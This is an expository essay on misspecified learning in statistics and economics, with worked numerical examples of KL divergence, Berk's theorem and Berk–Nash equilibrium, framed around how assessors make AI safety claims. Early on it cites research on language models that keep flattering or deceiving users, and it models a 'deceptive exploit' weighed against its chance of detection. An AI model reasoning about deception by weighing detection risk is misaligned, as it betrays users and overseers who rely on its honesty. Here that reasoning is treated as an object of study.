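# How the real environment differs from an agent's hypotheses about it, and why safety claims depend on the difference

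## What separates the real process from an agent's hypotheses about it?

An agent that acts under uncertainty relies on hypotheses about how its actions lead to outcomes. The theory of misspecified learning, which developed between statistics and economics, studies agents who cannot learn the correct hypothesis from any amount of data, because it is not among those they consider. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI to explain why a language model might keep flattering or deceiving its users even where honesty would bring better results. This matters for safety because an argument that a system will behave well usually assumes something about what the system will learn, which depends on what it is able to learn.

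### The decision problem

A decision problem has a set of actions, a set of outcomes and a utility function, which assigns a number to each pair of an action and an outcome. The objective process, written Q, gives the true probability of each outcome for each action. The agent does not know Q but has a model class, which is a set of candidate rules Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ in a set Θ.

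Take an agent with two actions. The safe one always pays 10. The risky one pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. (These payoffs come from an experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the safe action was honest conduct and the risky one a deceptive exploit with some chance of detection.) If the chance of failure is p, the risky action is worth

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−100) = 100 − 200p.

This equals 10 when p = (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45, the break-even probability. In general, it is the success payoff minus the safe payoff, divided by the success payoff minus the failure payoff. The formula depends only on the payoffs, so anyone who accepts them gets 0.45, whatever they think the actual risk is. If the failure payoff were −1,000 instead of −100, the break-even probability would drop to 90/1,100, or about 0.08.

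Now suppose the true risk of failure is 0.6. The risky action is then worth −20, and choosing it over the safe one loses 30 per round on average. But suppose the agent's model class contains only risks from 0 to 0.1. The risky action is worth between 80 and 100 under each of these hypotheses, and therefore under any weighting of them. The agent prefers the worse action by at least 70, even though it knows the payoffs and does the arithmetic correctly.

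The agent also gives its hypotheses weights, called the prior before it sees any data and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight therefore stays at zero. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) observed that if a person is virtually certain that a coin's unknown bias lies outside some range, no evidence can change that.

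### When a model class is misspecified

A model class is misspecified when it contains neither the objective process nor anything arbitrarily close to it. When the class does contain the objective process, the problem is realizable. The usual measure of closeness is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses against the true process. It is zero only when the two agree. For a true risk of 0.6 and a hypothesis of 0.1 it comes to

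0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75.

A hypothesis of 0.05 does worse, at about 1.14, and a hypothesis of zero risk does infinitely badly, because it rules out failures that do occur. So 0.1 is the best-fit hypothesis in this agent's class, and the agent's belief will settle on it after enough trials of the risky action. No choice of θ can reduce the gap below 0.75.

In Xu and colleagues' practical test, the class is misspecified if, for some action, even the best hypothesis has a divergence above zero. The test is sound but can miss cases. Suppose an agent has two risky actions and assumes that both fail at the same unknown rate, when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Each action has a hypothesis that fits it perfectly, but no single hypothesis fits both, so the class passes the test even though it is misspecified. Widening the range of θ does not help, because every hypothesis would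 still give both actions the same rate. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016), which sets out an equilibrium concept for agents with wrong models, gives the everyday example of a consumer who takes a nonlinear price schedule to be linear and so responds to the average price when the marginal price is what matters.

No run of failures can contradict all the hypotheses of the agent capped at 0.1, because any run is possible when the risk is above zero. If the agent could imagine only a risk of exactly zero, the first failure would contradict it, and Bayes' rule would have nothing left to rescale. With risks up to 0.1 included, failures merely look like bad luck, even though six or more in ten tries has only about 1 chance in 7,000 under the agent's most pessimistic hypothesis. A person would probably start to doubt the hypotheses at that point, but the agents in this theory do not.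 *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a more recent survey of the field, states the assumption explicitly: the evidence never directly falsifies the model, and the agents never consider that it might be wrong. This assumption suits a bias the agent is unaware of, but it is much stronger for an agent who knows its model is an approximation.

### Three errors that can look alike

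An agent can misjudge the risk even when the true risk is among its hypotheses. Suppose a second agent considers every risk from 0 to 1, and its prior has a mean of 0.5. It estimates that the risky action is worth 0, so it takes the safe action, which gives a reward of 10. Because that reward is the same under every hypothesis, the agent learns nothing about the risk from it, and even a hundred thousand safe rounds leave its prior unchanged. If the true risk is 0.2, the risky action is worth 60, and the agent forgoes 50 a round indefinitely. The safe action is the right choice if the true risk is 0.6, but the agent never tests whether it is.

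This is identification failure, in which the truth is in the class but the agent's actions never produce the data that would single it out. Economists had a theory of such cases well before they had one of misspecification. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as Esponda and Pouzo recount in the survey, each player's beliefs must be right about what actual play reveals but can be wrong about everything else. Looking ahead does not always solve the problem, since an agent may reasonably decline to experiment when it expects to lose too much by doing so. In the running example, one try lowers the agent's expected payoff by only 10 by its own estimate, so a patient agent would probably try, but it might well not if the payoff from failure were catastrophic.

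A third agent has the truth in its class and collects the right data, but starts with too little weight on the truth. It holds two hypotheses: a risk of 0.1 with weight 0.999, and a risk of 0.6, the true one, with weight 0.001. It begins by valuing the risky action at just under 80. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by six, and each success multiplies them by 4/9. Suppose failures and successes alternate for eight rounds and every later round is a failure. After ten rounds the weight on 0.6 is about 0.65, but the agent still values the risky action at about 15 and takes it again. After the eleventh round, another failure, the weight rises to 0.92, the perceived value falls to about −12, and the agent switches to the safe action. Over those eleven rounds it has lost 300, while the safe action would have earned 110.

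More data of the same kind will correct the agent with the lopsided prior. The agent that always plays safe needs a different kind of data, which it gets only by trying the risky action now and then. Neither kind of data helps the agent capped at 0.1, so somebody has to change its hypothesis class. A short record of behaviour may not be enough to show which repair a system needs. Over those eleven rounds, for example, the capped agent and the agent with the lopsided prior make identical choices.

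### The assessor

An assessor also has to supply the figure of 0.6. The assessor is the person or body that makes a safety claim, which could be a company's evaluation team, a regulator, or a theorist who writes down an example. The assessor has no direct access to the objective process either and depends on a model of it. The assessor also needs a model of the agent, including which hypotheses are in its class and how it weighs them.

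The assessor can be wrong about the environment or about the agent. Suppose the assessor tests the risky action in a setting where it fails 30 percent of the time. The assessor then values the action at 40 and does not object when the agent prefers it to a sure 10. But if the risk in deployment is 60 percent, both are mistaken. The assessor may also be right about the risk but wrong about the agent. Xu and colleagues wrote system prompts meant to simulate an agent confined to risks between 0 and 0.1. Their hypothesis is that a language model given such a prompt really is confined in this way.

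A claim about the running example can be about the objective process, the agent's hypotheses, or both. "The risky action is worth −20" is about the objective process, and "The agent values it at 80 or more" is about the agent's hypotheses. "This agent will lose money in use" is about both, so its reliability depends on how well the assessor knows each.

Much of economics long worked without distinguishing the agent, the assessor and the real process. Under rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics since the 1970s, people's beliefs match the probabilities that the economist's own model generates. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), Sargent, who helped establish the approach, called it a "communism of models", in which the agents inside the model, the econometrician studying them and God all share one model. He considered this a strength,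 because the theory determines people's beliefs and leaves no free parameters to adjust. He also conceded that economists cannot discuss differences between people's models within such a theory. Anyone who separates the agent, the assessor and the process can no longer rely on the theory to determine beliefs, and has to specify what the agent can believe and defend that choice.

### Where the distinction comes from

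Savage's 1954 book contains part of the idea. His "world" is whatever the person is concerned about. A state is a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, and exactly one state is true. An act assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils the whole omelet, Savage goes from two states to four. He handles every gap in the person's knowledge by adding states, so the list includes the true state by construction, a guarantee that theories of misspecification drop.

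Savage knew the guarantee was impractical, because a complete list would oblige a person to choose one policy for their whole life in advance. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. He therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", which are simplified problems taken from the large one, and admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing them. He forms small worlds by neglecting distinctions between states. He mentions separately that a person may leave out states that seem virtually impossible. The agent that stops at 0.1 has left out states in a similar way, but the truth was among those it omitted.

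An agent can be rational in Savage's sense and still have inaccurate beliefs about its environment. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but as Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, they do not require accuracy. Binmore's example is a roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on that feeling. The player's probabilities differ from the wheel's frequencies but violate no axiom.

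In an unpublished 1973 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green distinguished an objective game from the subjective games in the players' minds. They asked when an equilibrium could exist if the full distribution of outcomes, not just the average, had to match the players' expectations. Frank Hahn argued the same year that an equilibrium is a state in which learning is exhausted, and in 1975 Alan Kirman modelled firms that hold erroneous theories of their market. Esponda and Pouzo credit Arrow and Green with the distinction, but note that the earlier framework allowed fewer kinds of error, did not establish that equilibria exist and did not explain how learning would lead to one. The early work also made no systematic use of statisticians' results on learning from wrong models, notably those Robert Berk published in 1966.

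The 2016 paper separates the real process from players' hypotheses in its definition of a game. Each game consists of an objective game, which fixes what really happens, and a subjective model, which lists the distributions over consequences that each player thinks possible. Players don't need to understand the structure that produces their payoffs, as long as they have some set of probability rules linking what they do to what they get. Xu and colleagues apply this definition to AI systems, with a system's responses as the actions and user feedback or reward as the consequences.

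### The objection that there is no true probability

All of this presupposes that "the true risk is 0.6" means something, which a serious tradition in the philosophy of probability denies. In the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti stated his thesis as "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether and witches. *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post, reproduces part of the preface with comments. On his account, probabilities express somebody's uncertainty, whether the process behind the events is random or fully determined. A person forecasting a table of digits is in the same position whether the digits are random or come from the expansion of π. If de Finetti is right, the exploit in the running example succeeds or fails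 on each occasion, but there is no true risk for the agent to be wrong about.

De Finetti still found a use for talk of unknown probabilities, and Savage explains how. Suppose a person regards a sequence of trials as exchangeable, meaning that the order of successes and failures doesn't affect how probable the person finds them. De Finetti proved that this person's probabilities are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance and spreads weights over its possible values. So "the risk is at most 0.1" can be translated into a statement about the agent's own expectations. For every n, the agent gives n failures in a row a probability of at most 0.1 to the power n, which for three failures is 1 in 1,000. The agent must also be nearly certain that no more than about a tenth of the trials in a long series will fail. If six tenths fail, we can call its forecast bad without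 mentioning objective chance. This works less well for events that happen once, including some of the failures people worry about most.

Another reply is that the framework needs no metaphysics. In Esponda and Pouzo's account, a modeler postulates both the objective game and the agents' possibly incorrect view of their world. The "true" process is therefore an assumption made by whoever analyses the agent. A follower of de Finetti who assesses a system can read 0.6 as their own probability that it will fail. "Misspecified" then means that the agent has ruled out something to which the assessor assigns some probability.

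That seems enough to keep the definitions usable, but two assessors with different models can still disagree about whether the same agent is misspecified, and there may be no fact that settles the matter before the outcomes come in. A safety claim that begins "given the true process" depends on the assessor's assumption about that process, and an assessor can be as wrong about it as the agent is.

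## What does a learner come to believe when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

Statisticians studied the case of an agent that observes outcomes but cannot affect them, where the objective process Q draws each outcome independently from the same distribution. They found that the agent usually becomes certain of its best-fit hypothesis, however far that hypothesis is from the truth. They had largely worked out this case before economists took up the harder one, in which an agent's own actions determine what it observes.

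### How KL divergence measures fit

In symbols, the KL divergence of a hypothesis Q_θ from the true process is

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = E_Q[log q(Y) − log q_θ(Y)],

where q(Y) and q_θ(Y) are the probabilities of the outcome Y under the truth and under the hypothesis, and E_Q is the average over outcomes as they really occur. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the two matters. If the coin is fair and the hypothesis puts heads at 0.25, the divergence is 0.144. If the coin really has a 0.25 chance of heads and the hypothesis is that it is fair, the divergence is 0.131.

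Because the average is taken over real outcomes, each mistake counts against a hypothesis in proportion to how often the outcome occurs. A badly wrong probability for a rare outcome may count against it very little, as long as that probability is not zero.

### Berk's theorem

Take two hypotheses, Q_1 and Q_2. By Bayes' rule, the agent's log odds between them after t outcomes are

log(prior odds) + the sum over i = 1, …, t of log[q_1(Y_i)/q_2(Y_i)].

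The terms of the sum are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average tends to KL(Q ‖ Q_2) − KL(Q ‖ Q_1). If Q_1 fits better, this limit is a positive number d. The log odds then grow roughly as t × d, so the odds grow exponentially. The prior odds contribute a fixed amount, which eventually becomes negligible compared with the sum.

The argument holds even if neither hypothesis is true. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. In the modern version in Esponda and Pouzo's survey, this is the set of best-fit hypotheses. The weight on any closed set that excludes the best-fit hypotheses shrinks exponentially, and it shrinks faster the worse the hypotheses in that set fit.

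Going from two hypotheses to a continuum requires extra conditions. The parameter set must be compact and the likelihoods continuous, so that the averages converge for all hypotheses at once. The ratios between true and hypothesized probabilities must stay within a bound whose average is finite, which excludes hypotheses that assign zero probability to things that happen. The prior must also put some weight near the best fit, because the posterior gives no weight where the prior gives none.

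Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and an agent that allows only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the chance of heads. The divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the agent's belief settles on 0.6, which has the smallest. If half of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3, the next-best hypothesis, grow by a factor of about 800. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the factor is about 10^29. But a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should have produced about 600 heads, give or take 15, and the agent has seen 500. The agent becomes more confident in 0.6 even as the evidence against it grows, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

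*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a post on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes an agent that assumes its data follow a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The data actually have mean 0 and variance 2. As data accumulate, the agent becomes certain that the mean is 0 and remains certain that the variance is 1, although the variance of the observed data converges to 2. The post adds that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model's predictions with the data and see the mismatch at once. Formal Bayesian updating does not include such a check.

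The agent in that example is right about the mean but too sure of it. Its 95 percent interval for the mean is too narrow by a factor of √2, so it contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that, under a wrong model, the posterior's spread no longer matches the real sampling error of the estimate.

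### Why Doob's theorem does not help

In 1948, Joseph Doob proved a very general convergence theorem that seems to give the agent a better guarantee. Diaconis and Freedman explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that it implies a Bayesian can be sure of converging on the truth.

The theorem guarantees this only under the agent's own prior. It concerns an imaginary experiment in which chance first draws a parameter θ from that prior and then draws the data from Q_θ. In that experiment, the agent's weight on any set of hypotheses is a martingale, meaning that its expected weight tomorrow, given what the agent knows today, equals its weight today. Because the weight stays between 0 and 1, it converges with probability one under that prior.

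Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads. It is certain that the long-run share of heads will be one of these two numbers, and if it were, the agent's belief would converge by Doob's theorem. The actual share tends to 0.5. The agent assigns zero probability to the set of sequences with that limit, so the theorem does not apply to them. Even when the hypotheses include the truth, the theorem allows convergence to fail on a set of parameter values with zero prior weight, and Esponda and Pouzo point out that the true value may be in that set. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only with respect to the agent's prior, and an assessor who cites it as evidence about the real process has assumed that this prior is right about the world.

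### When two wrong hypotheses fit equally well

Berk's theorem identifies the hypotheses on which the weight concentrates, but it doesn't guarantee that the weight settles on one of them. With the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75, the two divergences are equal and the drift d is zero. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, which crosses zero infinitely often and travels arbitrarily far in both directions. Whatever the prior, the learner's belief swings for ever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75.

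The agent is also rarely unsure along the way. A lead of ten heads gives odds of 59,049 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 5 × 10^47 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2018) proves a similar result for ranges of hypotheses. In one model, the chance of heads is above 1/2 + c, for some fixed c > 0, and in the other it is below 1/2 − c. When the coin is fair and the sample is large, the posterior probability of the first model is close to either 1 or 0, with equal chance, so the data strongly confirm one of two false models. Autzen regards this as a defect in Bayesian inference, because two equally wrong models should each get a probability near one half.

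Learning can even spoil a perfect forecast. In another of the *Finger-Puzzle Exercises*, the data come from an equal mixture of two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The agent believes that all the data come from one of these curves, and at first considers each equally likely. Its first forecast, which averages the two, is exactly right. As it learns, its belief wanders between the two curves and is hardly ever evenly split again.

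Exact ties must be rare in practice, but near-ties also cause trouble. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider the hypotheses that a coin's chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8 when it is actually 0.6. The data eventually favour 0.8, the better hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that they do not. If 0.8 were the truth, that chance would be under one in ten thousand. Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees, because they often have to choose between trees that are nearly equally right or wrong. According to *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, a Bayesian analysis of very large amounts of genetic data can become increasingly certain of an incorrect tree, apparently because its confidence grows faster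 than its accuracy.

### Best fit and rare disasters

When one hypothesis clearly fits best, the agent's belief settles on it. That hypothesis may be wrong, but it is the closest to the truth of those available, as measured by KL divergence. People sometimes find this reassuring, but whether they should depends on what the agent has to decide, because KL divergence ignores what is at stake in each outcome.

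Suppose the real process produces a disaster with probability 0.01 and otherwise produces one of two ordinary outcomes, A and B, in the ratio 60:40. The agent has two hypotheses. Model 1 gives the correct ratio of A to B but puts the chance of disaster at 0.0001. Model 2 gives the correct chance of disaster but puts the ratio of A to B at 75:25.

| | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
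| A | 0.594 | 0.5999 | 0.7425 |
| B | 0.396 | 0.4000 | 0.2475 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.036 | 0.054 |

Model 1 fits better, so the agent ends up believing it and underestimates the risk of disaster by a factor of 100, even though it sees disasters happen. Suppose 1,000 observations include ten disasters, with A and B in their true proportions. Each disaster multiplies the odds in favour of Model 2 by 100, but the 990 ordinary outcomes favour Model 1 so strongly that the final odds are about 35 million to one in its favour.

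The agent can now take a bet that pays 1 in an ordinary round and loses 1,000 in a disaster, or decline and get nothing. The bet breaks even if the probability of disaster is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The true probability is ten times that, so the bet loses about 9 a round on average. The agent accepts because it expects to gain 0.90 a round. It would have declined if it had believed Model 2, the worse-fitting hypothesis.

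The outcome depends on the numbers. If Model 2 had put A and B at 70:30, its divergence would have been 0.022 and the learner would have favored it. But the rarer the disaster, the less an error about it affects the outcome. Understating a small risk p by a factor of k adds about p × (ln k − 1 + 1/k) to the divergence, so for a given k the increase is proportional to p. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold understatement would add only 0.00036. The learner would then favor the model with that error over one that had the disaster exactly right but put A and B at 62:38 instead of 60:40.

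A simple check would show fairly quickly that Model 1 is false. In 300 observations, the real process produces two or more disasters about 80 percent of the time, but under Model 1 the chance of this is about 1 in 2,300. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), an online notebook, recommends a similar measure by Bruce Lindsay and a co-author, which grades a model by how many samples it takes to detect that the model is false. For the disaster with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the same check would need about 30,000 observations, which may be more than an assessor worried about very rare failures has.

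Statisticians more often complain that KL divergence is too sensitive to rare events. Jewson explains that the penalty for an observation grows without limit as its probability under the model approaches zero, so removing a single outlier can greatly change the best fit. Many of the methods in Jewson's review replace KL divergence with a measure that discounts outliers, but discounting them makes matters worse in the disaster example. One such measure is the sum of squared differences between the true and modelled probabilities, which is 0.00015 for Model 1 and 0.044 for Model 2. By this measure, Model 1 would fit far better than even the 70:30 version of Model 2.

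Discounting outliers makes sense if they are recording errors. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, makes a related point about a classic model in which a small share of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. The researcher wants to know about the rest of the data if that share is contamination, but about the whole population if the share is a genuine part of it. Both cases have the same mathematical model, so someone has to specify what the estimate is for. Armstrong distinguishes the quantity a researcher cares about from the "pseudo-parameter" that an estimator converges to when the model is wrong. The agent in the disaster example has learned a pseudo-parameter, but its bet depends on a different quantity.

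### When the class is large

Armstrong finds that researchers in much of this literature expand the model until they can defend it as correct. A separate problem is whether an agent's hypothesis class can be made rich enough to contain the truth in every case. With a very large class, a learner can fail to find the truth even when the class contains it.

If there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die, and the prior does not exclude the true probabilities, Bayesian estimates converge on them. With infinitely many outcomes, the estimates can converge on the wrong distribution. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior over all distributions on the positive integers that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. When that distribution is the truth, the posterior still converges on the geometric distribution with parameter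 3/4, so the agent becomes, as Diaconis and Freedman put it, "more and more convinced of the wrong answer".

The explanation is that a prior can put weight near the truth in one sense of "near" but not in another. In Freedman's sense, two distributions are close when they give similar probabilities to the first several faces, however many are compared. Such distributions can still differ greatly on later faces, which can make their KL divergence large. Esponda and Pouzo describe a prior as thin when it puts weight near the truth in Freedman's sense but none on distributions within a small KL divergence of it. Berk's argument needs weight on those distributions. So an assessor who has shown that the truth is in the class, and even that the prior puts weight near it in Freedman's sense, has not yet shown that the agent will learn it.

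Bayesian statisticians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like that, so Diaconis and Freedman gave an example with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed. The task is to estimate the centre of some data when the distribution of the errors is unknown but symmetric. The error distribution is given a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading weight over all distributions, here built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve. For some error distributions with a main peak at zero and a smaller peak on either side, the estimate ends up near a wrong value above the centre about half the time, and near a value equally far below the centre the rest of the time. The mean or median of the data would have found the centre.

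Their sketch of the proof connects the failure to Berk's work. In these cases the estimate behaves almost as if the agent had assumed exactly Cauchy errors, so the flexible class works like a small misspecified one. With three-peaked data, the Cauchy assumption has two equally good best fits, one on each side of the truth. But the same estimate is consistent whenever the true error distribution rises to a single peak and then falls, and for the infinite die Freedman found a family of priors with which the agent learns the truth, whatever it is.

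### A failure in ordinary regression

Despite these examples, an agent with a wrong model can miss its best fit, even if the prior puts weight there. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to infinite-dimensional models, with conditions on the size of the class and on the prior weight near the best fit. Grünwald and van Ommen emphasize that the conditions in such theorems are substantially stronger than those that suffice when the model is correct. They found that Bayesian inference can miss the best fit in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

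In the main experiment, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of four variables, plus noise. The agent doesn't know how many variables matter, so it considers models with up to 50 of them, or up to 100 in a second version. It assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but about half of the points have no noise at all, with every variable and the outcome equal to zero, and the rest are noisier to compensate. The noiseless points fit the true relationship exactly. The best-fit hypothesis uses the right four variables with the right coefficients and the right average noise.

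When the data satisfied the equal-noise assumption, Bayesian inference did very well. With the easy points mixed in, it favoured models with far too many variables. Over the first hundred observations, its squared error was about three times that of the best-fit hypothesis, and it predicted smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that with infinitely many variables it would probably never recover, although they have not proved this for regression.

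This happens because a Bayesian forecast averages over hypotheses, and an average can lie outside the class. Here the agent spreads its weight over many complicated hypotheses whose blended forecast gives the data a higher likelihood than the best single hypothesis does. Bayes' rule favors higher likelihood, so the blend persists. Any single hypothesis in this class whose likelihood is close to the best possible also has a squared error close to the best possible, but a blend with such a likelihood may not.

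One proposed repair is to learn more slowly. The agent raises each likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary updating, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and scores how well a single hypothesis, drawn at random from the current posterior, would predict the next one. A posterior that predicts well only by averaging its hypotheses' forecasts gets a poor score. Scoring the averaged forecast instead tends to select an η near 1, so it does not help.

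SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary updating when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. With the easy points included, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, as expected when half of them carry little information. But Grünwald's convergence proof for the method requires bounded likelihood ratios and applies to an average of successive posteriors. He and van Ommen also call their own test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this.

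A lower learning rate can also correct overconfidence. In the example with a true variance of 2 and an assumed variance of 1, setting η = 1/2 gives the interval for the mean exactly the right width. Jewson notes that in general no single rate does this for every parameter. Other departures from Bayes' rule may also be useful. Bervoets, Faure and Renou identify a way in which non-Bayesian updating can benefit a lone learner in Berk's setting.

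None of this supplies a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, the agent in the disaster example would still take the bet, because after the same 1,000 observations it would favour Model 1 by about 1,000 to one, instead of 35 million to one.

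## What changes when the agent's own actions decide what it observes?

Berk's theorem assumes that outcomes come from the same distribution whatever the agent believes. But an agent's actions can affect what it observes, and when its model is wrong, its best-fit hypothesis can depend on which actions it takes. For example, suppose the agent assumes that two risky actions fail at the same rate, but the true rates are 0.6 and 0.3. The best-fit rate is 0.6 if it takes only the first action, 0.3 if it takes only the second, and 0.45 if it takes each equally often. If its model were correct, the truth would fit best whatever the agent did.

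The agent's actions produce its data, the data determine which hypotheses fit best, and those hypotheses determine which action looks best next. If that action differs from the previous one, the data change and the loop starts again.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016) give an example based on a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard bell curve, so the comment has no effect. But the instructor overlooks regression to the mean and expects the second performance to equal the first plus the effect of the comment. Suppose the instructor starts by criticizing every below-average performance and praising the rest. The criticized performances average −0.8 and the ones that follow average 0, so criticism seems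 to raise performance by 0.8. Praise seems to lower it by 0.8 for the same reason.

The instructor responds by criticizing some above-average performances too, which changes the data. Suppose an undeserved comment carries a reputational penalty of twice the size of the performance. The process then stops when the instructor criticizes everything up to 0.88 standard deviations above average, or about 81 percent of performances. By then criticism seems to add 0.33 standard deviations and praise to take away 1.43, and both figures match the instructor's records.

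### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Let σ be a mixture of actions, where σ(a) is the share of rounds in which the agent takes action a. The misfit of a hypothesis under σ is its KL divergence for each action, averaged with these shares as weights:

K(θ, σ) = the sum over actions a of σ(a) × KL(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)).

Let Θ(σ) be the set of hypotheses for which K is smallest. The mixture σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ, meaning a set of weights on the hypotheses, such that

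1. every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected utility under μ, and
2. μ gives weight only to hypotheses in Θ(σ).

An equilibrium is pure if σ puts all its weight on one action, and mixed otherwise. An action the agent never takes has no weight in K, so the agent can believe anything about it that its model class allows. In a game with several players, each player has their own belief, and how well it fits also depends on the other players' actions.

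The main theorem is that if the agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof in Esponda and Pouzo's survey has three steps. First, if the actions converge to a*, then a* eventually makes up nearly all of the agent's history. Second, an extension of Berk's theorem shows that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit the data from a*. The original theorem does not apply directly because the agent's actions depend on earlier outcomes, so the data are not independent draws from one distribution. Third, the agent chose each action optimally under its belief at the time, and expected utility changes continuously with belief, so a* is optimal under some belief that puts all its weight on those best-fitting hypotheses.

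Behavior that is not an equilibrium therefore cannot last forever, so an assessor who is right about the objective process and the agent's model class can list the behaviors that could be permanent, without simulating the learning process.

In the 2016 paper, Esponda and Pouzo also prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one equilibrium if the set of hypotheses meets certain conditions. One condition is that if a hypothesis in the set rules out a possible outcome, the set must also contain hypotheses arbitrarily close to it that rule out no possible outcomes.

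To show why this matters, they describe an agent that chooses between A and B and observes a 0 or a 1. The true chance of a 1 is 1/4 with A and 3/4 with B. The agent has only two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance of a 1 is zero with A and 3/4 with B, and the payoffs make A the better choice. Under the second, the chance is 1/4 with both, and B is better. If the agent takes A in a positive share of rounds, the resulting 1s contradict the first hypothesis, so the second fits best and the agent should take B. If it always takes B, the first hypothesis fits perfectly and the agent should take A. There is therefore no equilibrium, pure or mixed. The agent's behavior still settles, because the first 1 it gets from A permanently rules out the first hypothesis. From then on it takes B, however badly the remaining hypothesis predicts the results of B.

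### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

Nash equilibrium has the same first condition, but its second condition is that beliefs are correct. Self-confirming equilibrium requires beliefs to be correct only about what actual play reveals. A self-confirming belief therefore has a divergence of zero for the actions the agent takes, while a Berk–Nash belief only has the smallest divergence that the class allows. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) traces self-confirming equilibrium to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993.

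| Equilibrium | Beliefs about actions taken | Beliefs about other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Correct | Correct |
| Self-confirming | Correct | Unrestricted |
| Berk–Nash | Best fit within the class | Restricted only by the class and the fit |

The three kinds of equilibrium are closely related when the hypothesis class contains the truth. The truth has a divergence of zero, so any hypothesis that fits equally well must also predict correctly for the actions taken. Every Berk–Nash equilibrium is then self-confirming. If the best-fit hypotheses also agree with each other about the actions not taken, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The agent that always plays safe when the true risk is only 0.2 is in a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium.

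A wrong model also doesn't always lead to a wrong action. Suppose a person earns an income equal to their effort x plus some bell-curve noise, pays a tax of 0.1 times the square of income, and bears an effort cost of x²/2. The best effort solves 1 − 0.2x = x, which gives 0.833. Someone who thinks the tax is a fixed proportion of income learns the average rate, 0.1x, and works too hard, at 0.909. Someone who thinks the tax is a straight line with an unknown starting point learns a slope of 0.2x and chooses exactly 0.833. Both are wrong about the shape of the tax, but the second person is right about the marginal rate, which is all that matters for the choice. (The numbers are new, but the comparison comes from Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper.)

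### The overconfident worker

The first main example comes from Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. They study a person who overestimates their own ability and is also learning about something else that affects the results. In the simplified version in Esponda and Pouzo's survey, a worker chooses an effort a and produces

Y = (ability + a) × return + noise.

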